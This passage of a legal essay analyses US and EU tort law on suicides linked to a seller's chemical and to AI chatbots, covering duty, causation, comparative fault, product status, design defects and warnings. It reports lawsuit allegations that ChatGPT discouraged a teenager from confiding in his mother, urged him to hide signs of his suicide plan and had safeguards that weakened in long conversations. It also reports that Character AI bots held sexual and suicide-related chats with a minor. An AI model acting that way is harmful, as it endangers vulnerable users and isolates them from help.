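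*Scott* does not bind courts in California, where the judge considers foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. A California judge could therefore accept much of Whitener's reasoning about causation and still dismiss a claim because the seller owed no duty. Families there can best use the decision as an example of a court that let claims against a seller proceed without a special relationship or proof of an uncontrollable impulse.

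### How much misuse creates a duty?

Amazon argued that there was no "principled basis for defining what frequency of misuse triggers the duty" to stop selling a product. Almost anything can be dangerous to someone who wants to die. If one report of a suicide were enough to trigger the duty, a retailer would have to withdraw an ordinary product or risk a jury deciding that it should have. The Reed Smith lawyers add that banning a product is a job for legislatures.

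Whitener replied that Amazon was overstating the decision, since the families had only survived a motion to dismiss and Amazon could still raise misuse as a defence. This describes the ruling fairly but does not answer the question. Amazon will face the same problem at trial, and neither the jury nor other retailers can learn from the opinion how many deaths are too many.

Hand's formula offers a better answer because it treats frequency as one factor and needs no fixed threshold. Suppose checking buyers' credentials would prevent one death in every 1,000 orders of the chemical, but only one in every 10 million orders of a common kitchen product. If the loss from each death is $10 million, the check is worth up to $10,000 per order of the chemical and only $1 per order of the kitchen product. A single report about the kitchen product would hardly change that result. A retailer would still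 have to guess how a jury would estimate these numbers, so Amazon's complaint about unpredictability still has some merit.

The objection also applies only to a duty to stop selling, and the families complained about much more than the sale. Amazon could have removed the chemical from its recommendations, or kept the relatives' reviews, while still selling it to laboratories. In *Washington Supreme Court Allows Suicide Kit Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed*, EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, doubts that Amazon was unable to tell how its customers were likely to use the product, since it collects extensive data about them to predict what they will buy.

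Amazon's objection is most convincing from a chatbot provider when a family challenges the product as a whole, since only a small share of conversations involve suicide. It is less convincing when the family challenges how one user's messages were handled, because the provider could change its response to that user without changing the service for everyone else.

### Is suicide a voluntary act?

Justice Mungia agreed with the result in *Scott* but wanted the court to abolish the suicide rule. He would also have recognised specific duties to warn buyers and to avoid supplying vulnerable people. His main argument concerned the word "voluntary". Courts in the old cases had assumed that a person who understands what they are doing chooses it freely.

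Mungia argued that other areas of law require more than understanding for an act to be voluntary. A guilty plea is invalid if it results from mental coercion, and an employee who signs an agreement under threat of dismissal has not signed voluntarily. He imagined a prisoner who receives painful electric shocks until he signs a confession. The prisoner knows what he is signing and could refuse, but nobody would call the confession voluntary. In Mungia's view, a suicidal person is in a similar position, because they are in overwhelming pain and see no other way to end it. His view had some support in the families' allegations that all four people had asked for help after taking the chemical, or had shown in other ways that they wanted to survive.

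One objection is that this account leaves too little room for individual autonomy. *Suicide, Contributory Negligence, and the Idea of Individual Autonomy* (Behnke, 2000) describes how malpractice cases raise the question of how mental illness affects autonomy in law. Someone who values autonomy can say that people make many serious decisions in pain, such as whether to have an operation or leave a marriage, and that we normally treat those decisions as theirs. In Mungia's examples, another person applies pressure to obtain the plea or the signature, whereas Amazon did not cause its customers' despair. Washington also allows some terminally ill adults to end their lives with prescribed medication, as Mungia acknowledges in a footnote, and that law would be hard to justify if nobody who was suffering could make such a choice.

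In *Scott*, Justice Gordon McCloud accepted most of Mungia's opinion but did not accept a single rule for every case. She wrote that courts had been wrong to presume that suicide was almost always voluntary, and that they should not now presume that it never is. She would have let the jury decide in each case. Her position fits the evidence better, since a decision made in a sudden crisis differs from one considered for years. It also makes trials harder, because jurors must judge the state of mind of someone who cannot testify.

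In deciding damages, Mungia would let jurors compare the seller's fault with that of the person who died. But if that person acted under duress, it is unclear why they should bear any fault.

### The parallel case in the federal courts

The families of Ethan McCarthy and Kristine Jónsson brought similar claims against Amazon in federal court. The two were 16 and 17, according to *Victory 9th Circuit Rules That Amazon Owes a Duty to Not Sell* (2026), by the families' law firm, C.A. Goldberg. The firm says that one of the mothers noticed a receipt for the chemical and called Amazon, which confirmed that it had cancelled the order, but the package arrived anyway. If that is true, Amazon had a chance to stop a particular sale, although the firm does not say whether the mother explained why she was worried.

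The trial judge dismissed the case in June 2023. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal in December 2024 but waited for the state court's decision in *Scott*, since Washington law governed the claims. It reversed the dismissal on 12 March 2026 in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc*. The court held that the families did not have to show that the chemical was defective, and that a jury could decide whether Amazon's alleged failure to warn had caused the deaths. Kristine had allegedly ruled out other methods because she feared pain, so a warning that this one was also painful might have changed her mind. That allegation helps to answer the Reed Smith lawyers' argument that no warning would have stopped such determined buyers.

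The decision is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent. The families did not appeal the trial judge's ruling that Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from some claims over other people's content, barred their claim about deleted reviews, so that ruling stands. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court in Seattle, which must also consider whether the families can sue over other alleged concealment.

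### California's rule

Most of the chatbot suits depend on California law, where the leading case is still *Tate*. Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had threatened and accused him in front of friends, relatives and business associates, and that he died by suicide as a result. The defendants argued that suicide always breaks the chain of causation. The court rejected that argument and set out different rules for intentional and negligent conduct.

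A defendant who intentionally causes serious mental distress is liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the suicide was unforeseeable or the person could have refrained. A defendant who was merely careless is liable if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. But if the person understood the act and could have refrained, the suicide is a superseding cause. Duniway thought that some other courts were too strict in denying recovery whenever the person had known what they were doing. The California Court of Appeal later described such an impulse as a form of mental unsoundness in *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co* (1978), and gave "insanity" a similarly broad meaning.

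Duniway left open whether a careless defendant escapes liability for a truly voluntary suicide that was reasonably foreseeable. The answer could decide many of the chatbot cases. He noted that a third party's act does not normally relieve a defendant of liability if the defendant could have foreseen it, and that the same might be true of an act by the person who died.

California courts have been more generous to plaintiffs where the defendant was responsible for the person's safety. *Jacoves v. United Merchandising Corp* (Grignon, 1992) concerned the death of Jonathan Jacoves, a 20-year-old whom a psychiatric hospital had discharged after about two weeks. On the day he left, he told an aide that he doubted he could keep a promise to his parents not to harm himself. Nobody told his parents or his doctors, and he died 11 days later. Grignon held that his suicide could not be a superseding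 cause because it was the risk that the hospital should have guarded against. Nor would the hospital be excused because his parents and doctors later failed to prevent it. However, the court dismissed the claim against the shop that had sold him a gun, because his distraught manner had not given the staff reason to know what he intended. It decided that claim on duty and did not rule on whether his suicide would otherwise have shielded the shop from liability.

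A family suing a chatbot provider could rely on either *Tate* or *Jacoves*, but evidence of earlier mental illness weakens a claim under *Tate* and supports one under *Jacoves*. *Tate* requires the defendant's carelessness to have caused the mental illness, which is much harder to show if the person had a long history of suicidal thoughts. Under *Jacoves*, a known history is the reason the defendant must take care. *Tate* better fits the claim over Mathias Habib, who allegedly had no earlier mental-health problems, and the Shamblins' claim that ChatGPT caused their son's illness. The Raines' evidence fits *Jacoves* better, because Adam allegedly told ChatGPT about his attempts and his past, but they would have to persuade the court to treat a chatbot provider more like a hospital than a shop.

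The rule for intentional conduct is harder to use because a company that designs a chatbot to keep people talking intends them to use it more, which is different from intending to cause them serious distress. *Tate* does not address strict liability for a defective product. OpenAI can argue that a voluntary suicide breaks the causal chain in those claims too, while the families can argue that *Tate* limits only claims based on carelessness.

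### Dividing the fault

Even if suicide does not end the claim, it may reduce what the family receives. Suppose a jury finds $2 million in damages and assigns 40 percent of the fault to the person who died and 60 percent to the provider. Under comparative fault, the family receives 60 percent of the damages, or $1.2 million.

States differ most when the jury puts more than half of the fault on the person who died. Jurors did so in the Iowa case summarised in Quimbee's *Mulhern v. Catholic Health Initiatives*, and the trial court entered judgment for the hospital. California has no 50 percent cut-off, so the widow in *Cabral* could recover something although her husband was 90 percent at fault. Tennessee favours the family even more, because a doctor there cannot use a patient's foreseeable suicide to reduce his own share of the fault, as Lexplug's *White Ex Rel. Estate of White v. Lawrence*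 explains.

| Rule | Family receives if the deceased was 40% at fault | Family receives if the deceased was 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| Comparative fault without a cut-off (California) | $1.2 million | $800,000 |
| Comparative fault with a cut-off above 50% (Iowa) | $1.2 million | Nothing |
| No reduction for a foreseeable suicide (Tennessee malpractice cases) | $2 million | $2 million |

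In the California case *Tate*, Duniway thought it would be anomalous to blame someone for an involuntary act that the defendant had caused. On that reasoning, a family could receive the full $2 million if it proves an uncontrollable impulse, and nothing if it doesn't. A 40 percent reduction for the suicide itself makes sense only if the court also allows claims over voluntary but foreseeable suicides.

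Courts disagree about when to compare fault. A law review article, *Duty of Care*, finds the decisions confusing but identifies the defendant's custody of the person and knowledge of the risk as the two most important factors. A chatbot provider has no custody of its users, so it can argue for reduced liability even if its systems had flagged the account. According to Geistfeld in Jotwell, most courts consider any mental impairment when judging an injured person's fault. That should lower the share of fault assigned to a user in a severe crisis, and so make the provider's reduction smaller.

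### Proving that the conversation made a difference

Even without the suicide rule, a family must show that the provider's carelessness was a substantial factor in the death, though it need not have been the only cause. Depression, trouble at school and a harmful series of conversations with a chatbot can all contribute to the same death.

Statistics about users in general may not be enough to prove that a chatbot caused a particular suicide. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 comparable people die by suicide each year, and a badly designed chatbot raises this to 15 among its heavy users. The chatbot would then account for one third of the suicides among heavy users. A jury that knew nothing else about a user who died could not conclude that the chatbot more likely than not caused that user's suicide. The statistics alone could support that conclusion only if the chatbot more than doubled the rate.

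Geistfeld proposes a more lenient approach in Jotwell. Because we rarely know for certain why someone took their own life, he argues that this uncertainty should not defeat a claim if the defendant substantially increased the risk. He is discussing people whom the defendant had already injured, for example in an accident. In those cases the remaining question is how far the harm extended, and courts accept less certain proof. A chatbot user usually has no earlier physical injury, but a family might be able to use his argument if it first proved that the chatbot had caused a distinct psychological illness.

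What the family must prove also depends on which mistake it alleges, and evidence that helps prove one may be useless for another. If the chatbot supplied information about a method, the provider will say the user could have found it elsewhere. If the chatbot discouraged the user from confiding in a parent, the jury must consider whether the user would otherwise have spoken and whether the parent could have helped. If the provider should have ended the conversation, the jury must consider what the user would have done next.

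Chat transcripts give families evidence that relatives usually lack after a suicide, when they have to reconstruct the person's last weeks from memories and scattered notes. A transcript can show what the user disclosed, what the chatbot replied, and how quickly the user's plans changed afterwards. The most persuasive passages are likely to be those in which the user hesitates. In the Massachusetts prosecution of Michelle Carter, which Toomey describes, 18-year-old Conrad Roy began a suicide attempt, stopped, and resumed it after Carter urged him to. The state's highest court upheld her conviction for involuntary manslaughter, reasoning that his first decision had ended when he stopped.

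The Raines allege a similar moment of hesitation, when ChatGPT asked Adam not to leave signs of his plan for his family to find. If the full log shows that he was about to leave them and then dropped the idea, that would be much stronger evidence than how many hours he spent online. The jury would still have to decide whether his family would have found the signs in time.

Jurors cannot tell from a chat log what the user would have done without the chatbot. The log also omits what the user read on other sites, said to friends or kept private. Users may exaggerate, test the chatbot's reactions or present a real intention as fiction. Selected extracts can mislead in either direction, because one lawyer can quote only the chatbot's worst replies and another only its referrals to a crisis line. Jurors will also need medical records, the user's searches on other services and testimony from people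 who knew them.

Psychiatrists can help interpret this material, but their training may not equip them to say, as *Tate* requires, whether a person they probably never met had the power to refrain at a particular moment. *Suicide Cases in Civil Law* (1990) concluded that courts apply such tests so variably that expert witnesses have no clear guidelines. One expert might take calm, organised messages on the last day as a sign that the user was still in control, while another might think he could no longer imagine an alternative.

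## Whether a chatbot is a product, and when its design is defective

Under strict liability, families would not have to prove what the provider knew, which is the hardest part of many negligence claims. But strict liability applies only to products, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. It takes that position in the coordinated California cases and, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports, in a Florida federal court hearing three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University.

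The Raines' case shows why it matters whether a chatbot is a product. On the facts in their complaint, OpenAI may have learned only after GPT-4o's launch that the model's safeguards weakened in long conversations. A jury could find that OpenAI wasn't negligent if it had no reason to suspect the weakness, but under strict liability the design can be defective even if nobody at OpenAI had noticed the danger. Strict liability can also apply to other businesses that brought a product to its user, such as a retailer or the maker of a faulty component.

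### Services and ideas are not products

Courts often start from section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), which defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. Services do not count, even when a business sells them. A patient injured by a dentist's careless drilling must therefore prove negligence, while the maker of a defective drill can be strictly liable.

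ChatGPT has features of both a product and a service. It answers each user individually and runs on its provider's computers, as a service might. But the provider builds one model and offers it to millions of people, and no employee exercises judgement over a particular conversation. The usual reasons for strict liability also apply. The maker can improve the design and spread the cost of injuries across all its customers, while a user cannot inspect the model for hidden dangers. However, those reasons would also justify strict liability for many services, so they cannot by themselves establish that ChatGPT is a product.

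In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that a book is a product as a physical object, but the ideas in it are not. Two people had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both fell critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, arguing that false information made the book a defective product. The court feared that strict liability would deter people from sharing their thoughts and theories. It also rejected the negligence claim because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts.

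The court distinguished the mushroom encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products after errors in them contributed to plane crashes. It compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. It also suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product. A user can treat a chatbot much like a chart, by asking it to convert a column of figures, or more like the encyclopedia, by asking what Marcus Aurelius thought about death.

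### How *Garcia* separated the app from its words

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida had little Florida authority to guide her. Florida follows an older section of the Restatement that gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but does not define the term. She found that courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products but disagree about virtual platforms. A Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a case where a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who said the app had distracted the driver. That complaint concerned how the app worked, not any idea it expressed.

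Conway sorted Garcia's allegations in the same way. Some concerned content, such as the characters' sexual conversations with Sewell and their remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design. It allegedly did not confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

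Lawyers on both sides have reason to describe this ruling as broader than it is. One of Garcia's legal teams announced in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the language model behind the app was a product and "not merely a service". A client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster has a similarly sweeping title, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Conway's holding covers only the design claims. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) more carefully describes the ruling as extending to chatbots the function-by-function approach that a federal court in California had taken to social media.

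The ruling also came early in the case, and Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such intermediate wins might give plaintiffs "false hope". Because the parties settled, no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning in that case. Nor does a federal trial judge's reading of Florida law bind the California judge handling the OpenAI suits.

### When the harmful feature is what the chatbot says

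Conway's distinction is easy to apply to features that are separate from the text. A provider can check ages or send alerts to parents without changing the chatbot's replies.

The distinction between a chatbot's design and the ideas it expresses is harder to apply to its habits of speech. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida counted the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and writing "Uhm", as design, although they consist of words. The classification still makes sense, because the objection is to a pattern that runs through millions of conversations and that the company can change in all of them at once, not to the idea that "Uhm" expresses. The same is true of GPT-4o's flattery and its habit of ending replies with an invitation to continue.

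Design-defect claims are harder to justify when the harm comes from a single statement. ChatGPT allegedly told Adam Raine that it was wise, for the time being, not to open up to his mother. If a book had given that advice, *Winter* would protect its publisher from strict liability. Conway reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". But on that reasoning, a plaintiff could turn almost any bad idea into a design claim by blaming the system that let it through. The false passages in the mushroom book reached readers only because the publisher printed it without checking the facts, yet the Ninth Circuit did not treat the publisher's process as a defective design.

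A better test is whether the plaintiff can describe both the defect and its repair as general features of the system. A claim that the chatbot does nothing as an account accumulates flags meets this test, because the provider can change that for all users. A complaint about one unwise sentence meets it only if the plaintiff can connect the sentence to a pattern, such as a tendency to agree with users who want to keep a secret.

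Information about suicide methods falls between the two. A refusal rule is a general feature, and OpenAI allegedly had a working one for song lyrics. But such a rule must identify the forbidden subject, so the alleged defect is partly in the ideas that the chatbot conveys. The main reason for the decision in *Winter* is weaker here, because there is no author whom strict liability might discourage from writing. Strict liability could still deprive readers of information, because a provider might make its chatbot refuse nurses, novelists and worried parents as well. Conway did not have to resolve this so early in the case, when she also declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

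### Two tests for a defective design

Once a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the family must show that its design was defective. California's tests for this come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when it began to tip, and falling timber hit him after he jumped clear. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff could prove a design defect in either of two ways.

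Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The court later limited this test, in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), to cases where people know from everyday experience what minimum safety requires. For example, drivers know without expert help that a car should not explode while stopped at a traffic light, but not how its wheels should behave in a particular collision.

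Parents who think of ChatGPT as a homework aid can say with similar confidence that it should not discourage a 16-year-old from confiding in his mother. But they have no settled expectation about how many flagged messages should trigger a response. Another problem with the test is that consumers expect less safety from a product they know is dangerous. As the chatbot suits become better known, providers could argue that ordinary users no longer expect chatbots to be safe in a crisis.

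The other test is risk-utility, which California courts call risk-benefit. As Groban restated it in *Gilead*, the jury weighs how serious and how likely the danger is against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. This resembles Hand's formula for negligence, except that under *Barker*, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

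The Restatement (Third) is less favourable to plaintiffs because it requires them to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that omitting it made the product unreasonably unsafe. California treats an alternative design as one consideration in the risk-benefit test, and in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) Florida's Supreme Court refused to require one. Even in these states, plaintiffs would be unwise to go to trial without proposing an alternative, since jurors can hardly judge the drawbacks of a safer design without a description of it.

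### Ending or redirecting a conversation

The families' most obvious proposal is that a chatbot should respond differently after the provider's software repeatedly flags a user's messages for self-harm. In this invented example, 100,000 users a year each send at least five flagged messages in one week, and the chatbot currently does not change how it responds to them. Some of these users are in danger. Others are writing a novel, grieving for a friend, or describing thoughts they have had for years and do not intend to act on.

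The provider could make the chatbot end the conversation and display a crisis line. Or it could have the chatbot keep talking but give no information about methods, never encourage secrecy, and keep asking whom the user could call.

Both changes would hurt some people. Someone who is alone at night may feel worse when the replies stop, or may move to a service with fewer safeguards. Suppose that ending the conversation would prevent 12 deaths a year but lead to 5 others, and would cost each of the 100,000 users $200 in lost help, comfort or work. Redirecting would prevent 10 deaths and lead to 1. It would cost each user only $50, but the provider would spend $10 million a year to run it. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the two designs compare with the present one as follows:

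| Alternative design | Lives saved, on balance | Value of those lives | Cost to users and provider | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the conversation | 7 | $70 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| Redirect the conversation | 9 | $90 million | $15 million | $75 million |

Both alternatives are better than the present design, so a jury that accepted these numbers should find that design defective. But if the provider already redirected conversations, a family arguing that it should have ended them would lose, because ending them would save fewer lives and cost more than redirecting them.

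The result depends most on how many deaths a change would cause. If ending conversations led to 10 deaths instead of 5, it would save only two lives on balance, and their $20 million value would exactly equal the change's cost to users. Neither side is likely to have a reliable figure for these deaths, so the burden of proof could decide the case. *Barker* puts that burden on the provider, which has to justify its design, while the Restatement (Third) puts it on the family, which has to show that the alternative was reasonable.

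The parties would also argue about the threshold. Adam Raine's family says 23 of his messages scored above 90 percent for self-harm, so a rule triggered by five such messages would have applied to him at some point. His parents would still have to show that it would have been triggered early enough to make a difference. A lower threshold would have triggered the rule sooner, but it would also interrupt more people who are writing novels or mourning.

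### What the social media cases add

In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), young people who said social media had harmed them claimed that Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube had deliberately addicted children. Judge Carolyn Kuhl held that the platforms were not products for the purposes of product liability, but she still let a negligence claim proceed, along with a claim that Meta had concealed the dangers. She dismissed the other claims.

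The federal court in California took a different approach a month later. According to Conway, it looked at particular functions of the platforms and found some of the alleged defects comparable to defects in tangible property. The two rulings show that a plaintiff's choice of court can determine whether strict liability is available, even when the complaints describe the same apps.

Kuhl also had to separate design from content. She called it critical to her decision that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that design features caused their injuries. But she noted that parts of the complaint blamed what other users had posted. For example, it could be read as attributing some plaintiffs' eating disorders either to the platforms' design or to the images on them. Moving from product liability to negligence did not remove this difficulty. During the trial that followed, the defendants repeatedly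 objected to questions that came close to addressing content, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social* (2026).

The plaintiff at that trial was a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who said that compulsive use of social media as a child had worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported that Meta was responsible for 70 percent, or $4.2 million, and YouTube for the remaining $1.8 million. The claims included a failure to warn users about the risks, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Kuhl refused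 in June to set the verdict aside, and Meta appealed in July.

The verdict shows that a California jury can hold a company liable for how it designed an online platform even after a judge has ruled that the platform is not a product. It is weaker evidence of what juries will usually decide. The next Los Angeles trial was due to test the claims of two more teenagers, but Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reported that Meta had settled with both by 30 October. Three days later, Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026) reported that Snap, the only remaining defendant, had settled too.

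Suits by states have led to much larger sums, though these are no guide to what a family could recover for one person's death. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harmed children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. In August Meta agreed to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state and territory over harm to teenagers. In October a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion more, but that penalty came after a jury found that the company had misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech.

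If the judge in the OpenAI cases followed Kuhl, the families would lose their strict liability claims and the benefit of *Barker*'s burden of proof. The Raines' negligence claims also refer to defective design and inadequate warnings, so their lawyers might have to restate them as claims about how OpenAI ran its service. The families would have one advantage over K.G.M. because OpenAI's own system wrote the replies they complain about, whereas much of what she saw on social media came from other users. But this also makes it harder to separate their design claims from content.

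### Whether a maker owes more than a product without defects

A little over four months after the K.G.M. verdict, the California Supreme Court cast doubt on negligence claims against manufacturers when no defect is involved. In *Gilead*, it held only that the company owed the patients no duty over its delay in developing a safer HIV drug. But Groban also expressed "significant doubts" that a manufacturer's duty of care extends beyond designing, making and marketing products that are free from defects. He reasoned that a wider duty would let plaintiffs avoid the established tests by asking a jury whether the company had behaved reasonably in general.

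The majority left that wider question open. Chief Justice Guerrero wrote separately that the court should have settled it, because in her view its precedents already required proof of a defect in any negligence claim against a manufacturer over its product.

A provider could cite *Gilead* against a family that faults it for releasing a safety feature too slowly. Groban warned that the patients' theory could make a carmaker liable for not offering automatic emergency braking sooner, even if its existing cars were reasonably safe. The Raines make a similar-sounding complaint when they allege that OpenAI had technology for examining whole conversations and did not use it to protect Adam. But the patients conceded that their existing drug was not defective, and the Raines make no such concession about the ChatGPT Adam used. They can argue that the missing safeguard made that product defective,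 and Groban wrote that plaintiffs can still claim negligent design by pointing to a better alternative.

The safer design in *Gilead* was also much more speculative. When the company stopped work on the newer drug in 2004, it had tested the drug for two weeks in a trial with 30 participants, and it expected further trials and approval to cost about $100 million. If OpenAI already had working software that could detect a crisis across a whole conversation, it would have faced far fewer unknowns in using it. OpenAI could reply that nobody knew whether intervening based on what the software detected would help or hurt users.

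OpenAI will find it difficult to rely on *Gilead* while arguing that ChatGPT is a service. Groban's doubts concern the duty of manufacturers, whose obligations courts have defined through the law on defective products. If ChatGPT is not a product, that law gives no obvious reason to narrow the ordinary duty of care, and OpenAI would be in much the same position as Meta after Kuhl's ruling. OpenAI can invoke *Gilead* if ChatGPT is a product, but it must then also face strict liability.

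To escape this dilemma, a provider might ask for chatbots to be treated like prescription drugs. California exempts these drugs from strict liability for design defects because its Supreme Court feared, in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), that companies would otherwise develop fewer useful drugs or release them later. Excessive caution can also delay the benefits of chatbots. However, a new drug reaches patients only after regulators have examined the results of large trials, and no American law requires comparable approval for a chatbot.

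### Europe's new rules

American courts are divided on whether a chatbot is a product, but the European Union has settled the question by legislation. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, whether the software runs on the user's device or on the supplier's computers, so a provider could not avoid it by calling its chatbot a cloud service. In the United States, a bill called the AI LEAD Act would also treat AI systems as products.

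The directive does not solve the problem in *Winter*, because its preamble states that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result under the old rules in *KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when its columnist had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. European providers will therefore probably argue that a harmful reply is information, while families will argue that the system that produced it was badly designed.

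The definition of a defect resembles California's consumer expectations test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users, and how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. A manufacturer that still controls its software cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after release if an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, caused it. This rule suits chatbots well because providers can change them every week.

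Victims can claim for medically recognised damage to psychological health, as well as for death and physical injury. This could help people like the plaintiffs in California who say ChatGPT caused delusions but suffered no bodily harm. Distress without a recognised medical condition would not be enough.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. This matters more in Europe than in the United States, where broad discovery is routine. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

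In a suicide case, the directive's presumptions would help more with proving a defect than with proving causation. Language models are technically complex, so a family might obtain a presumption that the design was defective. Causation is difficult because a suicide can have many causes in a person's life. A provider could argue that the presumption exists to help claimants who can't see how the software works, and that it doesn't cover uncertainty about a user's state of mind. The directive also lets courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was at fault, so European judges may have to decide how that rule applies to suicide.

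Member states must also pass their own laws to put the directive into effect by 9 December 2026. If a country misses that deadline, a family there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the family may be able to seek compensation from the state for the delay.

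The old rules still apply to products on the market before the deadline, which could lead to disputes about software that changes constantly. Under the directive's preamble, an update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release at the time of the update. A model launched in 2027 should fall under the new rules, but lawyers may disagree about a chatbot from early 2026 that has since received only small changes.

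## Warning users about a danger

A family that cannot propose a safer design may still argue that the provider should have warned users about the existing chatbot's dangers. The Raines' original complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), alleges that OpenAI gave no warning that users could become psychologically dependent on ChatGPT, that its safety features were easy to get around, or that minors faced special risks.

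### What a supplier has to disclose

Section 388 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts contains the traditional negligence rule. It applies to anyone who supplies a chattel, meaning a movable object, for someone else to use. The supplier is liable for physical harm from the object's expected use if it

- knows or has reason to know that the object is likely to be dangerous for that use,
- has no reason to believe that the users will realise the danger, and
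- fails to take reasonable care to inform them of it.

The plaintiff must prove all three conditions. *Mele v. Turner* (Andersen, 1986) rejected a claim that failed on the second. John Mele, an 18-year-old student in Washington state, was mowing his neighbours' lawn. He reached into the mower's discharge chute to clear wet grass while the engine was running, and the blade injured four of his fingers. The casing carried a warning to keep hands and feet from under the mower, but Mele said he had not seen it because grass clippings covered it. The court held, five to four, that his neighbours had no duty to warn him, because he admitted knowing that he should not put his hand under the machine. The dissenters argued that the test was what the neighbours had reason to believe Mele knew, rather than what he actually knew, and that the neighbours had never seen him use a mower.

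The dissenters' version of the test would help some chatbot users. A provider knows little about a new user, but it may have months of messages from an existing one. If ChatGPT's memory recorded that Adam Raine called the chatbot his "primary lifeline", OpenAI had some reason to think he did not see the danger of relying on it.

Section 2(c) of the Restatement (Third) holds commercial sellers to a stricter standard for what they should have known. A product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe. A risk can be foreseeable even if the company never tested for it. The Raines describe California's strict liability rule as similarly covering dangers that were known or knowable from the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. They allege that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost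 entirely with single prompts. If tests with longer conversations would have exposed a weakness, OpenAI may have had to warn about it even if no employee had noticed it.

OpenAI can reply that a chatbot is neither a chattel nor a product. After Judge Kuhl accepted a similar argument in the social media cases, the plaintiffs tried to bring a negligent failure-to-warn claim that did not rely on product law. In March 2024 the Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected that claim because the plaintiffs had alleged no facts to support it, but Kuhl allowed them to try again. Two years later, a failure-to-warn claim reached the jury in the K.G.M. trial.

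### When the danger is obvious

A supplier need not warn users of a danger they can see for themselves. Amazon relied on this rule in *Scott*, quoting *Mele*. Anyone who buys a lethal chemical to die already knows that it can kill.

In his separate opinion in *Scott*, Justice Mungia answered that a buyer may know this and still not understand what the chemical does. The families alleged that Amazon could not reasonably believe its customers understood how quickly and painfully the chemical acted or knew that its effects were irreversible. After taking it, two of the four people who died sent messages suggesting they expected to recover. Mungia added that Washington's courts treat a failure to appreciate risks and consequences as a hallmark of youth, and that Amazon allegedly knew young people were buying the chemical.

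Mungia's argument is persuasive about pain and irreversibility, because learning about either might make someone hesitate. It is less persuasive about lethality, because a warning that stresses how deadly a product is gives a person who wants to die no reason to stop. His reading of § 388 is also not binding in Washington, since the majority relied on the general duty of care. Whitener answered Amazon's point about obvious danger by saying that a customer's misuse does not remove the seller's duty, but that does not settle what the customers understood.

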